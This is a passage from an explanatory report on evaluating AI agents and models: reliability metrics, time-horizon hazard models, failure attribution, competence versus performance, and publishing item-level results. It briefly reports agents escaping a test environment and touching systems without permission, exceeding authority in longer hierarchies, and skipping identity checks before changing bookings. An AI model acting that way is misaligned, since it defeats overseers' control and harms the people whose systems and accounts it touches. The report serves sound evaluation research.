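The forecasts assume that the line stays straight beyond the test and that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. The evidence that the line stays straight covers deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test, and forecasting for billions of requests would mean extending it much further. The experiments didn't examine the assumption about prompts, because an AI model wrote them for both the tests and the simulated deployments. Real attackers change their prompts when one fails,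 which could make the riskiest prompts more dangerous than forecast.

Jones and colleagues suggest building the tests from past user requests or a small trial release. They also propose updating the forecast as new requests arrive, so that developers can see whether the risk is rising faster than expected.

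## How do errors arise and spread in long agent tasks?

An agent that repairs a program or books a trip may take hundreds of steps, and one mistake can spoil everything after it. Suppose a task has 100 steps, the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the result. The agent will complete the task only 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). If it notices and fixes half of its mistakes before they do damage, it will complete the task 61% of the time (0.995¹⁰⁰).

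Mistakes carry forward because later steps treat earlier results as facts. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that retrieves an outdated procedure. The language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it and makes the wrong repair, even though no single component seems to have failed.

A correct result can also hide a harmful step. A customer-service agent might change the right booking without first checking the customer's identity. A grader that checks only the final state of the database will pass the run, even though the agent would have made the same change for a stranger.

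### The constant-hazard model

METR, a research non-profit, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a human expert. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. It doesn't measure how long the agent can work alone, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation for why success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent has the same chance, h, of making a fatal mistake in each minute of human working time. To complete a task of t minutes it has to survive every one of them, so

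success rate = (1 − h)ᵗ

If T is the 50% time horizon, then (1 − h)ᵀ = 1/2, and the formula becomes

success rate = (1/2)^(t/T)

The success rate halves with every extra T minutes, as the amount of a radioactive substance does with every half-life. Solving for t gives the longest task on which the agent reaches a success rate of p:

horizon at p = T × ln(p) / ln(0.5)

For an agent with a 50% horizon of 10 hours, the model predicts:

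| Required success rate | Longest task |
|---|---|
| 25% | 20 hours |
| 50% | 10 hours |
| 80% | 3.2 hours |
| 90% | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 9 minutes |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds |

The model also explains why an agent that can do a day's work can't necessarily finish a two-day task by working for two days. If it has a 50% chance of getting through each day's work, it has only a 25% chance of getting through both days. Ord took the model's rough fit to METR's data as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

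### How well the model fits METR's data

The model predicts that an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. The table compares this prediction with METR's estimates for three AI models from 2025. Ord gives the figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, quotes METR's figures for the other two.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon, predicted | 80% horizon, METR's estimate |
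|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
| o3 | 92 min | 30 min | 20 min |
| GPT-5 | 137 min | 44 min | 25 min |

All three estimates are shorter than predicted. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), likewise found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth of 50% horizons. Part of the gap may come from errors in the human completion times. METR (2026) expects these errors to make 80% horizons look too short and the most capable models' 50% horizons look too long.

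Newer models are harder to use as a check because they succeed at most of the tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has warned since May 2026 that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with that set of tasks.

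### Does the risk of failure stay constant?

Hamilton (2026) tested the assumption by adding one parameter, κ, which lets the risk change during a task:

success rate = (1/2)^((t/T)^κ)

The risk is constant if κ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if κ is below 1. Hamilton's estimates were below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading ones, and about 0.37 for people. These estimates changed Ord's mind, and in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* he says that agents probably do better on very long tasks than the constant-hazard model predicts, and worse on short ones. With κ at 0.6, the agent with a 10-hour horizon would succeed on 35% of 20-hour tasks instead of 25%. But its 80% horizon would fall from 3.2 hours to 1.5, and its 99% horizon from 9 minutes to about 31 seconds.

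Even the 31-second estimate depends on the choice of curve. METR's logistic curve fits the data about as well as Hamilton's, but Ord notes that it gives a 99% horizon 20 times as long. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result. So nobody can work out from a 50% horizon how long an agent can be trusted with work that must almost never fail.

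An agent's risk of failure can seem to fall during long tasks even if the agent doesn't become more careful as it works. Suppose an agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour without failing on half of the tasks, and a 10% chance on the other half. Its success rate is 50% on one-hour tasks and 41% on two-hour tasks (the average of 81% and 1%). A constant 50% risk per hour on every task would give 25% on two-hour tasks. The risk seems to fall only because most of the tasks that reach the second hour are easy ones.

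In METR's data, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that in 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all succeeded or all failed. That figure would have been about 60% if the runs had been independent and success had depended only on the agent and the task's length. Many failures on long tasks therefore come from something in the task that the agent can't do, rather than from a chance mistake along the way.

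The time a task takes humans is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each of METR's 228 tasks was for 26 models and found that difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans 2 minutes and those that take 30. Under the constant-hazard model, by contrast, an agent with a 15-minute half-life should succeed on 91% of 2-minute tasks and only 25% of 30-minute ones.

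The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) calculates that a systematic error in these times as large as the typical difference between people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But the rate at which horizons double changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which much real work lacks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports that 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's data were 33 times as long as those based on figures from inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as those from inside Google. Those ratios depend on the extrapolation as well as on the work. METR has since added longer and more open-ended tasks (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Models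 are still weaker at tasks that need judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments, than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

### Twelve measures of reliability

A time horizon combines all failures into one success rate. Rabanser and colleagues instead measured four aspects of reliability in 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that remained after an audit, and 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that involves browsing the web and working with files.

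Each agent did every task five times, with the temperature at zero where the model supported it. The researchers also had GPT-4o reword each task in five ways. In separate tests, they made tools fail with a probability of 20% and changed the names and formats that the tools used. After each task, the agent rated its own confidence, and an AI judge searched the trace (the record of the agent's steps) for broken rules.

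Every measure runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better:

| Aspect | Measure | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Average of (2p − 1)², where p is a task's success rate over the five runs |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | 1 − average difference between runs in how often they use each type of action |
| Consistency | Order of actions | 1 − average share of steps that must change to turn one run's sequence into another's |
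| Consistency | Resources | e^(−v), where v is the average relative variation in cost, time and so on |
| Robustness | Tool faults | Accuracy with faults / normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Robustness | Changed environment | Accuracy with changed formats / normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Robustness | Reworded prompts | Accuracy with rewordings / normal accuracy, at most 1 |
| Predictability | Calibration | 1 − calibration error |
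| Predictability | Discrimination | Chance that a success has higher confidence than a failure |
| Predictability | Brier | 1 − Brier score |
| Safety | Compliance | Share of tasks with no broken rule |
| Safety | Harm | 1 − average severity in tasks with a broken rule (low 0.25, medium 0.5, high 1) |

If an agent succeeds in all five runs of a task, the task scores 1 for outcome consistency. Four successes give a score of 0.36, and three give 0.04. A task that the agent fails every time also scores 1, so the measure means little without the accuracy.

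The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. For consistency, the researchers first average the two action measures, then average the result with the outcome and resource measures. Robustness is the average of its three measures, and predictability is the Brier measure alone.

Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because averages hide rare disasters. Their safety score is 1 minus the product of the probability of a violation and its average severity. An agent that causes a high-severity violation in 1% of tasks scores 0.99, and so does one that causes a low-severity violation in 4%. If safety were a quarter of the overall score, these violations would lower either agent's overall score by only 0.0025. They therefore treat safety as a condition that an agent has to meet, whatever its other scores.

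### What improved and what didn't

Over 24 months of releases, overall reliability rose only a little, while accuracy rose much more. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

Calibration improved noticeably, especially in Claude models, and the newest models broke far fewer rules. Wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Most models already handled tool faults and changed formats well. Rewording the task still lowered accuracy in many models, though the latest were generally somewhat better.

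Outcome consistency stayed low. Agents took similar types of action from run to run but in a different order, and their resource use varied widely, particularly on GAIA. Discrimination improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where it got worse in some of the most recent models. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task.

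Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability is separate from capability, and point to two years in which accuracy rose much faster than reliability. An agent capable enough to succeed in every run under all conditions would also have perfect outcome consistency and robustness, but that doesn't help anyone decide whether to deploy an imperfect agent.

The predictability score still depends partly on accuracy, however. An agent that always states its true average success rate as its confidence gets a Brier measure of 0.75 if that rate is 50%, and 0.91 if it is 90%, even though its confidence is no better at identifying failures in the second case.

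Two benchmarks also cover only a small part of what agents do. With only 26 tasks on τ-bench, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of up to 8 points, so modest differences between models could be due to chance. The researchers used one scaffold (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its steps) per benchmark, and a different one might retry failed calls or check results more often. They set the temperature to zero, which may have made the agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use.

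### Finding the step that went wrong

A success rate doesn't show where a 200-step run went wrong, so researchers read traces. They look for the decisive mistake, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Then they label the cause and, if the run involved several agents, name the one responsible.

Suppose an AI travel agent misreads a date at step 3, mistypes a search at step 5 but corrects it, and books the wrong flight at step 9. A second agent then approves the booking at step 12. The failure becomes visible at step 9, but the decisive mistake is at step 3. The error at step 5 did no lasting harm. A correct check at step 12 would also have saved the task, so the developer may gain more from improving the check than from trying to prevent every misreading.

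Researchers can test such a diagnosis by correcting the suspected step and rerunning the rest of the task. They need several runs with the correction and several without it, because an agent that fails once may succeed on the next attempt without any correction.

Three studies from 2025 provide labelled traces for this work. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues) presents MAST, a set of 14 failure types developed from 150 traces of agents working in teams. The types fall into three groups: poor system design, misalignment between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Human labellers agreed well (κ = 0.88). The full collection has more than 1,600 traces from seven agent frameworks.

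Identifying the step that caused a failure is much harder than identifying the responsible agent. Zhang, Yin and colleagues collected failure records from 127 multi-agent systems for the Who&When dataset, described in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* People marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each record. The best automatic method named the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2%.

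TRAIL, by Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, tests whether a model can find every error in a trace, not just the decisive one. It contains 148 traces with 841 labelled errors, almost six per trace. The best model at the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 11%. Late-2026 models may do much better on both tests, but developers who use a model to diagnose failures should first compare its labels with human labels on a sample of their own traces.

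Looking for a single decisive step may also be a mistake. Pan and colleagues sort failures into four levels: components, the agent's working loop, its conduct, and the network of agents, including its human oversight. They apply all four to security tests in which agents reached real systems. An agent found a route out of the test environment, continued past the intended boundary, and affected systems it had no permission to touch, while supervision of the test was weak. Blaming only the step at which the agent found the route would overlook the other three problems.

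### When agents work in teams

A second agent can catch the first one's mistakes, but if every agent in a team leaves the checking to another, a mistake may pass through several agents without any of them looking for it. A developer can guard against this by assigning each check to a specific agent.

Even a careful check by another agent may miss a mistake if the two agents share weaknesses. In experiments that Pan and colleagues mention, agents built on the same model often failed together, so a developer can't estimate a team's reliability by multiplying its members' success rates. Pan and colleagues suggest independent verification as one control.

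Agents can also exceed their authority more often when work passes down a longer chain. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which this happened in some hierarchies, even when the agents completed more of the tasks. A developer who looked only at the completion rate would have judged the longer chain to be better.

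## What does a failure show about what the model can do?

A tired native speaker of English may say "swimmed" and still know that the word is "swam". Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence, which is what someone knows or can do, from performance, which is what they do on a particular occasion. Firestone (2020) applied this distinction to AI in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. A mistake shows that a system performed badly, but it is evidence of missing competence only after researchers have ruled out other causes.

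Psychologists have long had to work out whether infants and animals fail at a task because they lack the ability or for some other reason. In puppet shows, babies stare longer at an object that floats without support, so they probably expect objects to fall and drop toys only because they have poor control of their hands. Chimpanzees can't pronounce English, so researchers tried teaching one, Nim Chimpsky, sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar. Because he didn't have to speak, his failure is much better evidence that chimpanzees can't learn grammar than a failure to learn spoken English would be.

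Firestone drew three rules for fair comparisons from research on image classifiers:

- Give the machine human limits. Changes too small for people to see can make a classifier call a cat a dog. When researchers added a model of the human retina to the classifiers, the changes needed to fool them also made the cat look like a dog to people.
- Give people the machine's limits. Some classifiers label a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but they have to pick from a fixed list. People who had to choose from such a list agreed with the machine more often than chance.
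- Fit the task to each. People's accuracy drops suddenly when a patch of an image gets too small, while the machines' accuracy seemed to decline gradually. But the researchers had selected the patches using tests on people. With patches selected for machines, the machines' accuracy dropped suddenly too.

One failure held up under all three rules. Nine networks performed at or near chance when judging whether two shapes were the same. On one such problem, people needed six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million. Those networks were much simpler than today's broad models, but it is still true that a failure is better evidence about ability once other likely explanations have been ruled out.

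### One success and one failure

A single failure proves that a model doesn't always solve a problem, but not that it can't, because a model that solves the problem 70% of the time still fails three runs in ten. One checked success is enough to prove that the model can solve the problem at least once, though no number of successes can prove that it always will.

Failures can also come from the settings a model is run with. *Pencil Puzzle Bench* (2026) gave GPT-5.2 the same 300 logic puzzles at several levels of reasoning. The model solved one puzzle with no reasoning and 81 at the highest level. An evaluator who tried only the lowest level might have concluded that the model couldn't solve such puzzles. Even the score of 81 is hard to interpret, because 35% of the requests at the highest level failed before the model returned an answer. The model solved 27% of all the puzzles, but about 42%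 of those it answered.

A success can mislead too. A model that guesses on four-option questions will be right about a quarter of the time, and one that has seen the solution in training may only be repeating it. Success is better evidence of ability when the question is new, the answer is too long to guess, and someone has checked the reasoning.

Enough failures are evidence of inability. If a model fails 20 independent runs out of 20, its success rate under those conditions is probably below 14% (the 95% upper bound). Evaluators can then reword the prompt, add worked examples, or allow more reasoning and a longer answer. If the model still fails, inability is the most likely explanation, as it was for Nim.

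### What it means to have an ability

Reliable success at a task under some set of conditions is not enough to show that a model can do the task. For example, if a user tells a model to reply "42" to everything and then asks for 19 + 23, the model will be right every time without adding the numbers.

In 2019, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen showed that BERT, an early language model, did well on a test of whether one sentence implies another partly by checking whether the two shared words. It therefore tended to accept that "the doctor was paid by the actor" implies "the doctor paid the actor".

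Philosophers have often taken "she can do it" to mean "she would succeed if she tried." It is unclear whether a model tries to do anything, but when it answers an addition problem, evaluators can ask whether the best explanation of its answer is that it added the numbers. If it did, its answer should change when 20 replaces 19 in the problem, and stay the same when "plus" replaces the + sign. The model that always replies "42" fails the first check.

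On one account, a model has an ability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when its output counts as an attempt at the task. To test this, evaluators run many questions under several sets of conditions, discard the runs that weren't attempts, and measure the success rate in the rest. Refusals and memorised answers don't count as attempts, so they aren't evidence of whether the model has the ability.

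The account favors models in two ways. It counts success under any conditions, even with a prompt that few users would write, so a company should consider only the conditions it can provide. It can also leave out failures. If a model's answer changes when only the wording of a question does, the run may not count as an attempt, and the mistake then disappears from the results. Evaluators who use this method should report how many runs they discarded, since perfect results on 50 runs would show very little if the other 950 had been discarded.

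### Do failures on easy variants show a lack of understanding?

Leading models sometimes solve a problem and then fail a reworded version of it. Researchers interpret such failures in three ways.

Some people conclude that a model lacks understanding when it solves a problem but fails a variant of it. A person who understands addition can add apples as well as oranges, because the method doesn't depend on the fruit. If a model's success does depend on such details, it is probably using something narrower than the general method, as BERT did. Mirzadeh and colleagues drew a similar conclusion from GSM-Symbolic. This argument is strongest when the model fails the same variant every time and the variant is no harder than the original.

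Others attribute failures to limits on performance rather than a lack of ability. The same model, with no further training, often gets a question right when it has a better prompt or more time to reason, so it must already have had much of the ability it needed. People who understand a subject make careless mistakes too. Buckner's *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* uses the term "anthropofabulation" for scoring a machine against an inflated idea of what people can do. But this view can explain away any failure, so its supporters need to name the obstacle in advance and show that the model succeeds without it.

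A third group would measure how often a model fails at a task instead of asking whether it has an ability. *Capabilities for Better ML Engineering* (2022) proposes giving each capability a failure rate. It points out that engineers expect a model trained on examples to make occasional mistakes, so one mistake doesn't refute a capability. "The model can count objects" would become something like "with high reasoning and no tools, it correctly counts up to 20 objects in uncluttered photographs in 95% of runs". People can test this claim even if they disagree about what understanding is.

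The third view is the most useful for deciding whether to use a model, but a failure rate applies only to the kind of input that evaluators tested. To predict how the model will perform on other inputs, they need to know why it fails. The first two views lead to different predictions. Removing a superficial obstacle should remove most of the failures, but new variants should keep producing failures if the model lacks the general method.

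### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple started a public argument over exactly this question. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. They used four puzzles that they could make larger step by step:

- Tower of Hanoi: move a stack of n disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
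- Checker Jumping: swap n red and n blue checkers in a row with one empty space, which takes at least (n + 1)² − 1 moves.
- River Crossing: take n actors and their n agents across a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there.
- Blocks World: rearrange stacks of blocks to match a target.

The models included Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The researchers analysed 25 runs per model at each puzzle size, and a program checked every move. Accuracy fell as the puzzles grew and then collapsed to almost zero. Claude 3.7 Sonnet nearly always solved Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves), but models began to fail at around eight disks (255 moves). Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes only 11 moves.

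Near the point of collapse, the models wrote less reasoning, even though most were well below their length limits. Giving them the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping didn't help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models lacked general reasoning ability beyond a certain level of complexity.

Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied within days that the tests were at fault. River Crossing has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, so the study had marked models wrong for failing to solve unsolvable puzzles. Lawsen also argued that the full Tower of Hanoi answers were too long for the models' token limit. At about ten tokens per move, a limit of 64,000 tokens has room for 12 disks (40,950 tokens) but not 13 (81,910). When Lawsen asked for a short program that prints the solution for 15 disks, several models did this with very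 high accuracy.

Lawsen was right that some of the puzzles were impossible. Shojaee and colleagues later dropped River Crossing with six or more pairs and Tower of Hanoi with more than 12 disks. But the failures on River Crossing with three pairs still count, because that puzzle can be solved.

The length limit is a weaker explanation. With eight disks the full answer takes only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen acknowledges that most models failed well before they reached the limit. Lawsen suggests that they stopped early to keep the answer short. But Shojaee and colleagues found that the first illegal move with eight disks came at around move 40, and an illegal move is a mistake, not a decision to stop. Writing the program is also a different task from listing the moves, because it is a standard textbook exercise that a model could recall from training. Lawsen also ran too few trials for a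 firm result.

Rough figures suggest that the number of moves alone doesn't explain the collapse. If every move carried the same small risk of a slip, and that risk typically caused an error by move 40, models would finish the 31 moves of the five-disk puzzle only about half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always finished it, so the risk per move seems to rise with the number of disks.

In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) tested whether the length of the answers explained the failures. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, starting each request from the position it had just reached. Even with these short answers, the model failed consistently from about eight disks, with ten trials at each size. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often moving disks back and forth legally without reaching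 the goal.

River Crossing turned out very differently. When given only solvable puzzles, Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably took 100 pairs across in a boat for four, but struggled with five pairs in a boat for three. The larger puzzle takes 197 trips but is easy, because the solution repeats one pattern in which two pairs cross and one pair comes back. The number of moves is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro wasn't in Apple's study, so part of the improvement could come from the change of model.

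Together, the three studies support only the claim that several reasoning models of 2025 could not reliably write out the moves for Tower of Hanoi with eight or more disks without tools. They don't show that the models couldn't reason. The software engineer Sean Goedecke, quoted in *Not All AI Skeptics Think Alike*, objects that such puzzles test computer-like rule-following more than the reasoning needed for mathematics. But following a long procedure is useful in itself, and the failures matter to anyone who needs a model to do it without tools. Evaluating a model that will be allowed to run code requires a different test. None of these results is good evidence about the models of late 2026.

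### Potemkin understanding

People usually assume that a student who can define a haiku can also recognise one. In *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) question whether this assumption holds for models. They describe an interpretation of a concept as a function f, where f(x) is 1 if the example x fits the concept under that interpretation and 0 if it doesn't. A keystone is a minimal set of questions that a person could answer correctly only if they had the correct interpretation, f*.

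A model has "Potemkin understanding", named after the fake villages of Russian legend, if it answers the whole keystone correctly but f differs from f* somewhere else. For example, GPT-4o correctly explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme. When asked, it correctly said the words didn't rhyme.

The researchers tested seven models on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40% of the time at producing an example and 40% of the time at editing one. They misclassified about 28% of examples. The published failure rate for classification is 55% because the researchers doubled it so that random guessing would score 100%.

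A critique on the forum LessWrong, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects to the doubling and halves all the figures, although the 40% rates had never been doubled. Its other objections are stronger. Students often memorise a definition they can't apply, so a definition may not be a keystone even for people. The study also has no human baseline for the same tasks. Mancoridis and colleagues partly answer the objection about definitions. When they required some correct classifications as well as a definition, success on further questions was only modestly more likely.

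The formal definition also treats a model's interpretation as fixed, but a model can answer the same question differently in two runs. One wrong answer is enough to make f differ from f*, so a model that passes the keystone and then makes one mistake in 1,000 has Potemkin understanding. The label would also apply to a person who slips once, so the failure rates are more informative than the label.

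The researchers also checked whether each model's answers were consistent. Each model produced an example of a concept and then, in a separate query, judged whether the example fit. The two answers conflicted 32% of the time for GPT-4o and less than 2% of the time for o3-mini. In another test, models graded their own answers to new questions. One Claude model correctly wrote that two people whose parents' grandfathers were brothers are third cousins, then marked that answer wrong.

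The two tests rank the models very differently. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had one of the highest rates of self-contradiction but the lowest error rate in the grading test (18%), while o3-mini's grading error rate was 33%. If both tests measured a single quality, understanding, their rankings should be more alike. The study is still right to make the more modest claim that a good result on a human exam doesn't justify the same conclusions about a model as about a person.

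### When reports overstate a failure

Press reports often go further than the research. Jeffrey wrote in TechSpot's *AI flunks logic test* that such failures prove models are "not reasoning so much as rehashing patterns". Bowman warned researchers about the same habit in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), arguing that people who want to counter hype often overstate the limits of language technology, which damages their credibility and leaves society less prepared for more capable systems.

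A failure can make a model seem to lack an ability that it shows with a different prompt. Kevin Lacker asked GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, how many rainbows it takes to jump from Hawaii to seventeen, and it answered two. Other users found that GPT-3 could often recognise nonsense if the prompt gave it a way to reject silly questions, such as replying "yo be real".

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis published other failures that year. In one, they gave GPT-3 a story in which someone adds a little grape juice to cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued it by having the person drink the mixture and die. Later models don't make this kind of mistake, which shows that the failure wasn't a permanent limit of language models. Marcus and Davis may still have been right about GPT-3, because the success of later models doesn't show that GPT-3 understood that the juice was harmless.

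The limits of AI models can change quickly. In *Pencil Puzzle Bench*, models from before late 2024 solved almost none of the puzzles. At medium reasoning, the success rate rose from 6.0% for GPT-5.0 to 9.3% for GPT-5.2, and GPT-5.2 reached 27% with more reasoning. A new model or a higher reasoning setting could each have made a claim such as "AI can't solve these puzzles" out of date.

### A proof and a miscount

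Levent Alpöge of Anthropic used the company's model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, and released it on November 20, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, reports that Lean's community certified the proof as correct on November 21. The same month, Kelly and colleagues published *Humanity's First Exam*, in which leading models still miscounted objects in questions that most people find easy.

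The proof is about as strong as evidence from a single success can be. Nobody had proved the hypothesis before, so Claude can't have memorised a proof, and a proof with millions of computer-checked steps doesn't pass by luck. But it shows only that Claude and an expert who guided much of the work could find this proof. It doesn't establish a success rate on other open problems or show that Claude can do unrelated tasks such as counting coffee mugs.

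We could safely assume that a person who had proved the Riemann hypothesis could count mugs, because in people the first ability comes with the second. A model can have one ability without the other, so a miscount is no reason to doubt its proof.

Models that miscount objects in a picture may still be able to count. Evaluators could check this by describing the same objects in text, or by enlarging the part of the picture where the objects overlap. If the model then gets the number right, its problem is with seeing. The results of Humanity's First Exam suggest this explanation, since the models did best on mathematics and worst on images.

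Neither example is a fair sample of what models do. The proof settled a problem that had been open since 1859, so it is hardly typical of Claude's work. Kelly and colleagues kept only prompts that some model had failed. To support a claim about general ability, evaluators need to choose tasks without knowing how the models will do on them.

### What each pattern of failure supports

| Pattern | Claim it supports | Claim it weakens |
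|---|---|---|
| One failed run | The model sometimes fails this item | It always gets this item right |
| Some runs of an item fail and others pass | It is unreliable on this item | It can't do this item |
| Every run of one prompt fails, but its variants pass | Something in that prompt causes the failure | It can't do the task; it can do every version of it |
| Known items pass, but new ones of equal difficulty fail | It memorised some answers | Its score on the known items reflects its ability |
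| Failures disappear with a better prompt, more reasoning or a longer limit | The original conditions caused the failures | It lacks the ability |
| Failures continue after evaluators remove the suspected obstacle | Something else causes the failures | The obstacle explains the failures |
| It defines a concept but often misapplies it | A correct definition is weak evidence that it can use the concept | A good exam result means the same for a model as for a person |
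| It refuses the task | Its safeguards block the task | Users can rely on it for this task |
| The item has no solution or a wrong answer key | The test is faulty | The recorded score is accurate |
| Nearly all runs fail across many items, prompts and settings | It can't do the task under any conditions tested | It has the ability but performed badly |

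## What should a report of errors contain, and what do developers publish?

An overall accuracy score doesn't show whether a model fails the same items on every run, or passes known items and fails new ones. Readers need the result of every run on every item to see these patterns. Evaluators already have these results, because they calculate the score from them, but they seldom publish them.

### The case for publishing every result

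Burnell and colleagues argued in *Science* in 2023 that evaluators should. They proposed four guidelines:

1. Break results down by the features of a task that might affect performance, and explain any averaging.
2. Design benchmarks to test specific abilities, vary the important features systematically, and label each item with its features.
3. Publish every recorded result for each system on each item, such as success or failure, response time and the steps taken.
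4. Publish information about each item, including its labels, so that other researchers can do their own analyses.

A 2018 study by Gundersen and Kjensmo found that only 4% of papers at top AI venues fully reported their results. The study predates today's broad models, so the figure may not match current practice.

In one of their examples, an AI system was better overall than six radiologists at screening for breast cancer, but it missed several cancers that all six had found. A reader who saw only the overall result might conclude that the system should replace the radiologists, but the results for individual cases suggest using both.

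Breakdowns can also produce false alarms, because each group contains fewer items. If an evaluator runs 20 independent comparisons between groups that don't really differ, the chance that at least one passes the usual 5% significance test is 64% (1 − 0.95²⁰). Burnell and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the groups in advance where possible and correcting for the number of comparisons.

In 2026, *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* proposed a common format based on the third and fourth guidelines. Evaluators would publish each item, the test conditions, the model's response and its score whenever law and ethics allow. To show that this is practical, the researchers built the OpenEval archive, which supplied the data for the analysis of item discrimination described earlier. It holds more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to more than 160,000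 items. The format stores the original question separately from the exact prompt the model received, so readers can check whether two models took the same test.

The archive still has large gaps. The number of models per dataset ranges from 11 to 252. If all 444 models had answered all 160,000 items once, there would be about 71 million responses, so the archive holds at most about 15% of the possible model-item pairs. Two models in it may have answered few of the same items.

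### Objections to publishing item-level results

The most serious objection to publishing test items is that they can end up in the training data of later models. OpenEval replies that a public record helps developers filter test items out of their training data and helps outsiders investigate suspected leaks. But the filtering only happens if developers want to do it.

*What information should AI evaluators share?* is more cautious. This paper from ISED, the Canadian government department that set up Canada's AI safety institute, points out that developers can use released items to generate similar training material, so evaluators have to withhold a large proportion of a test to reduce that risk substantially.

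The two positions overlap, because the OpenEval researchers accept private test sets, access for verified researchers only, and release after a fixed delay. Evaluators can also publish the results without the questions, in a table that lists the item number, the task and the outcome of each run. Readers can use this table to calculate confidence intervals, compare two models item by item and find recurring failures. Someone outside the company would still need to see the questions to check the answer key.

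Burnell and colleagues acknowledge that privacy can also prevent publication, but point out that psychology and medicine have made progress on sharing data despite considerable privacy problems. The concern is strongest for tests built from real user requests, which can identify a person even without a name. Evaluators can change the details, as the NOHARM researchers did with their medical cases, or publish only the results.

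The effort required is a weaker objection, because the responses already exist and nobody has to run the model again. Evaluators still have to convert, check and upload the files. An archive also needs people to maintain it for years, which takes more work than any single release.

Many researchers also fear that others will find flaws in their systems or use the data to publish a discovery first. Burnell and colleagues suggest giving each set of results a citable identifier, so that its creators get credit for later discoveries. Credit does little to reassure researchers who fear criticism, because the results are released partly so that others can find flaws. Journals, conferences and funders could instead require researchers to publish their results. A rule that applies to everyone would also protect honest developers, who now look worse than their competitors if they alone publish their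 failures.

### What current guidance asks for

Several public bodies published voluntary guidance in 2026. NAAIMES wrote its guide for outside evaluators who run automatically graded tests, and ISED's advice is for evaluators of all kinds. *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), drafted for NIST, contains templates that developers can fill in when they release a model.

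An older standard comes from researchers outside government. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, consulted 23 experts and wrote 28 criteria for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological abilities. The table compares what the four documents ask for, with a dash where there is no specific request:

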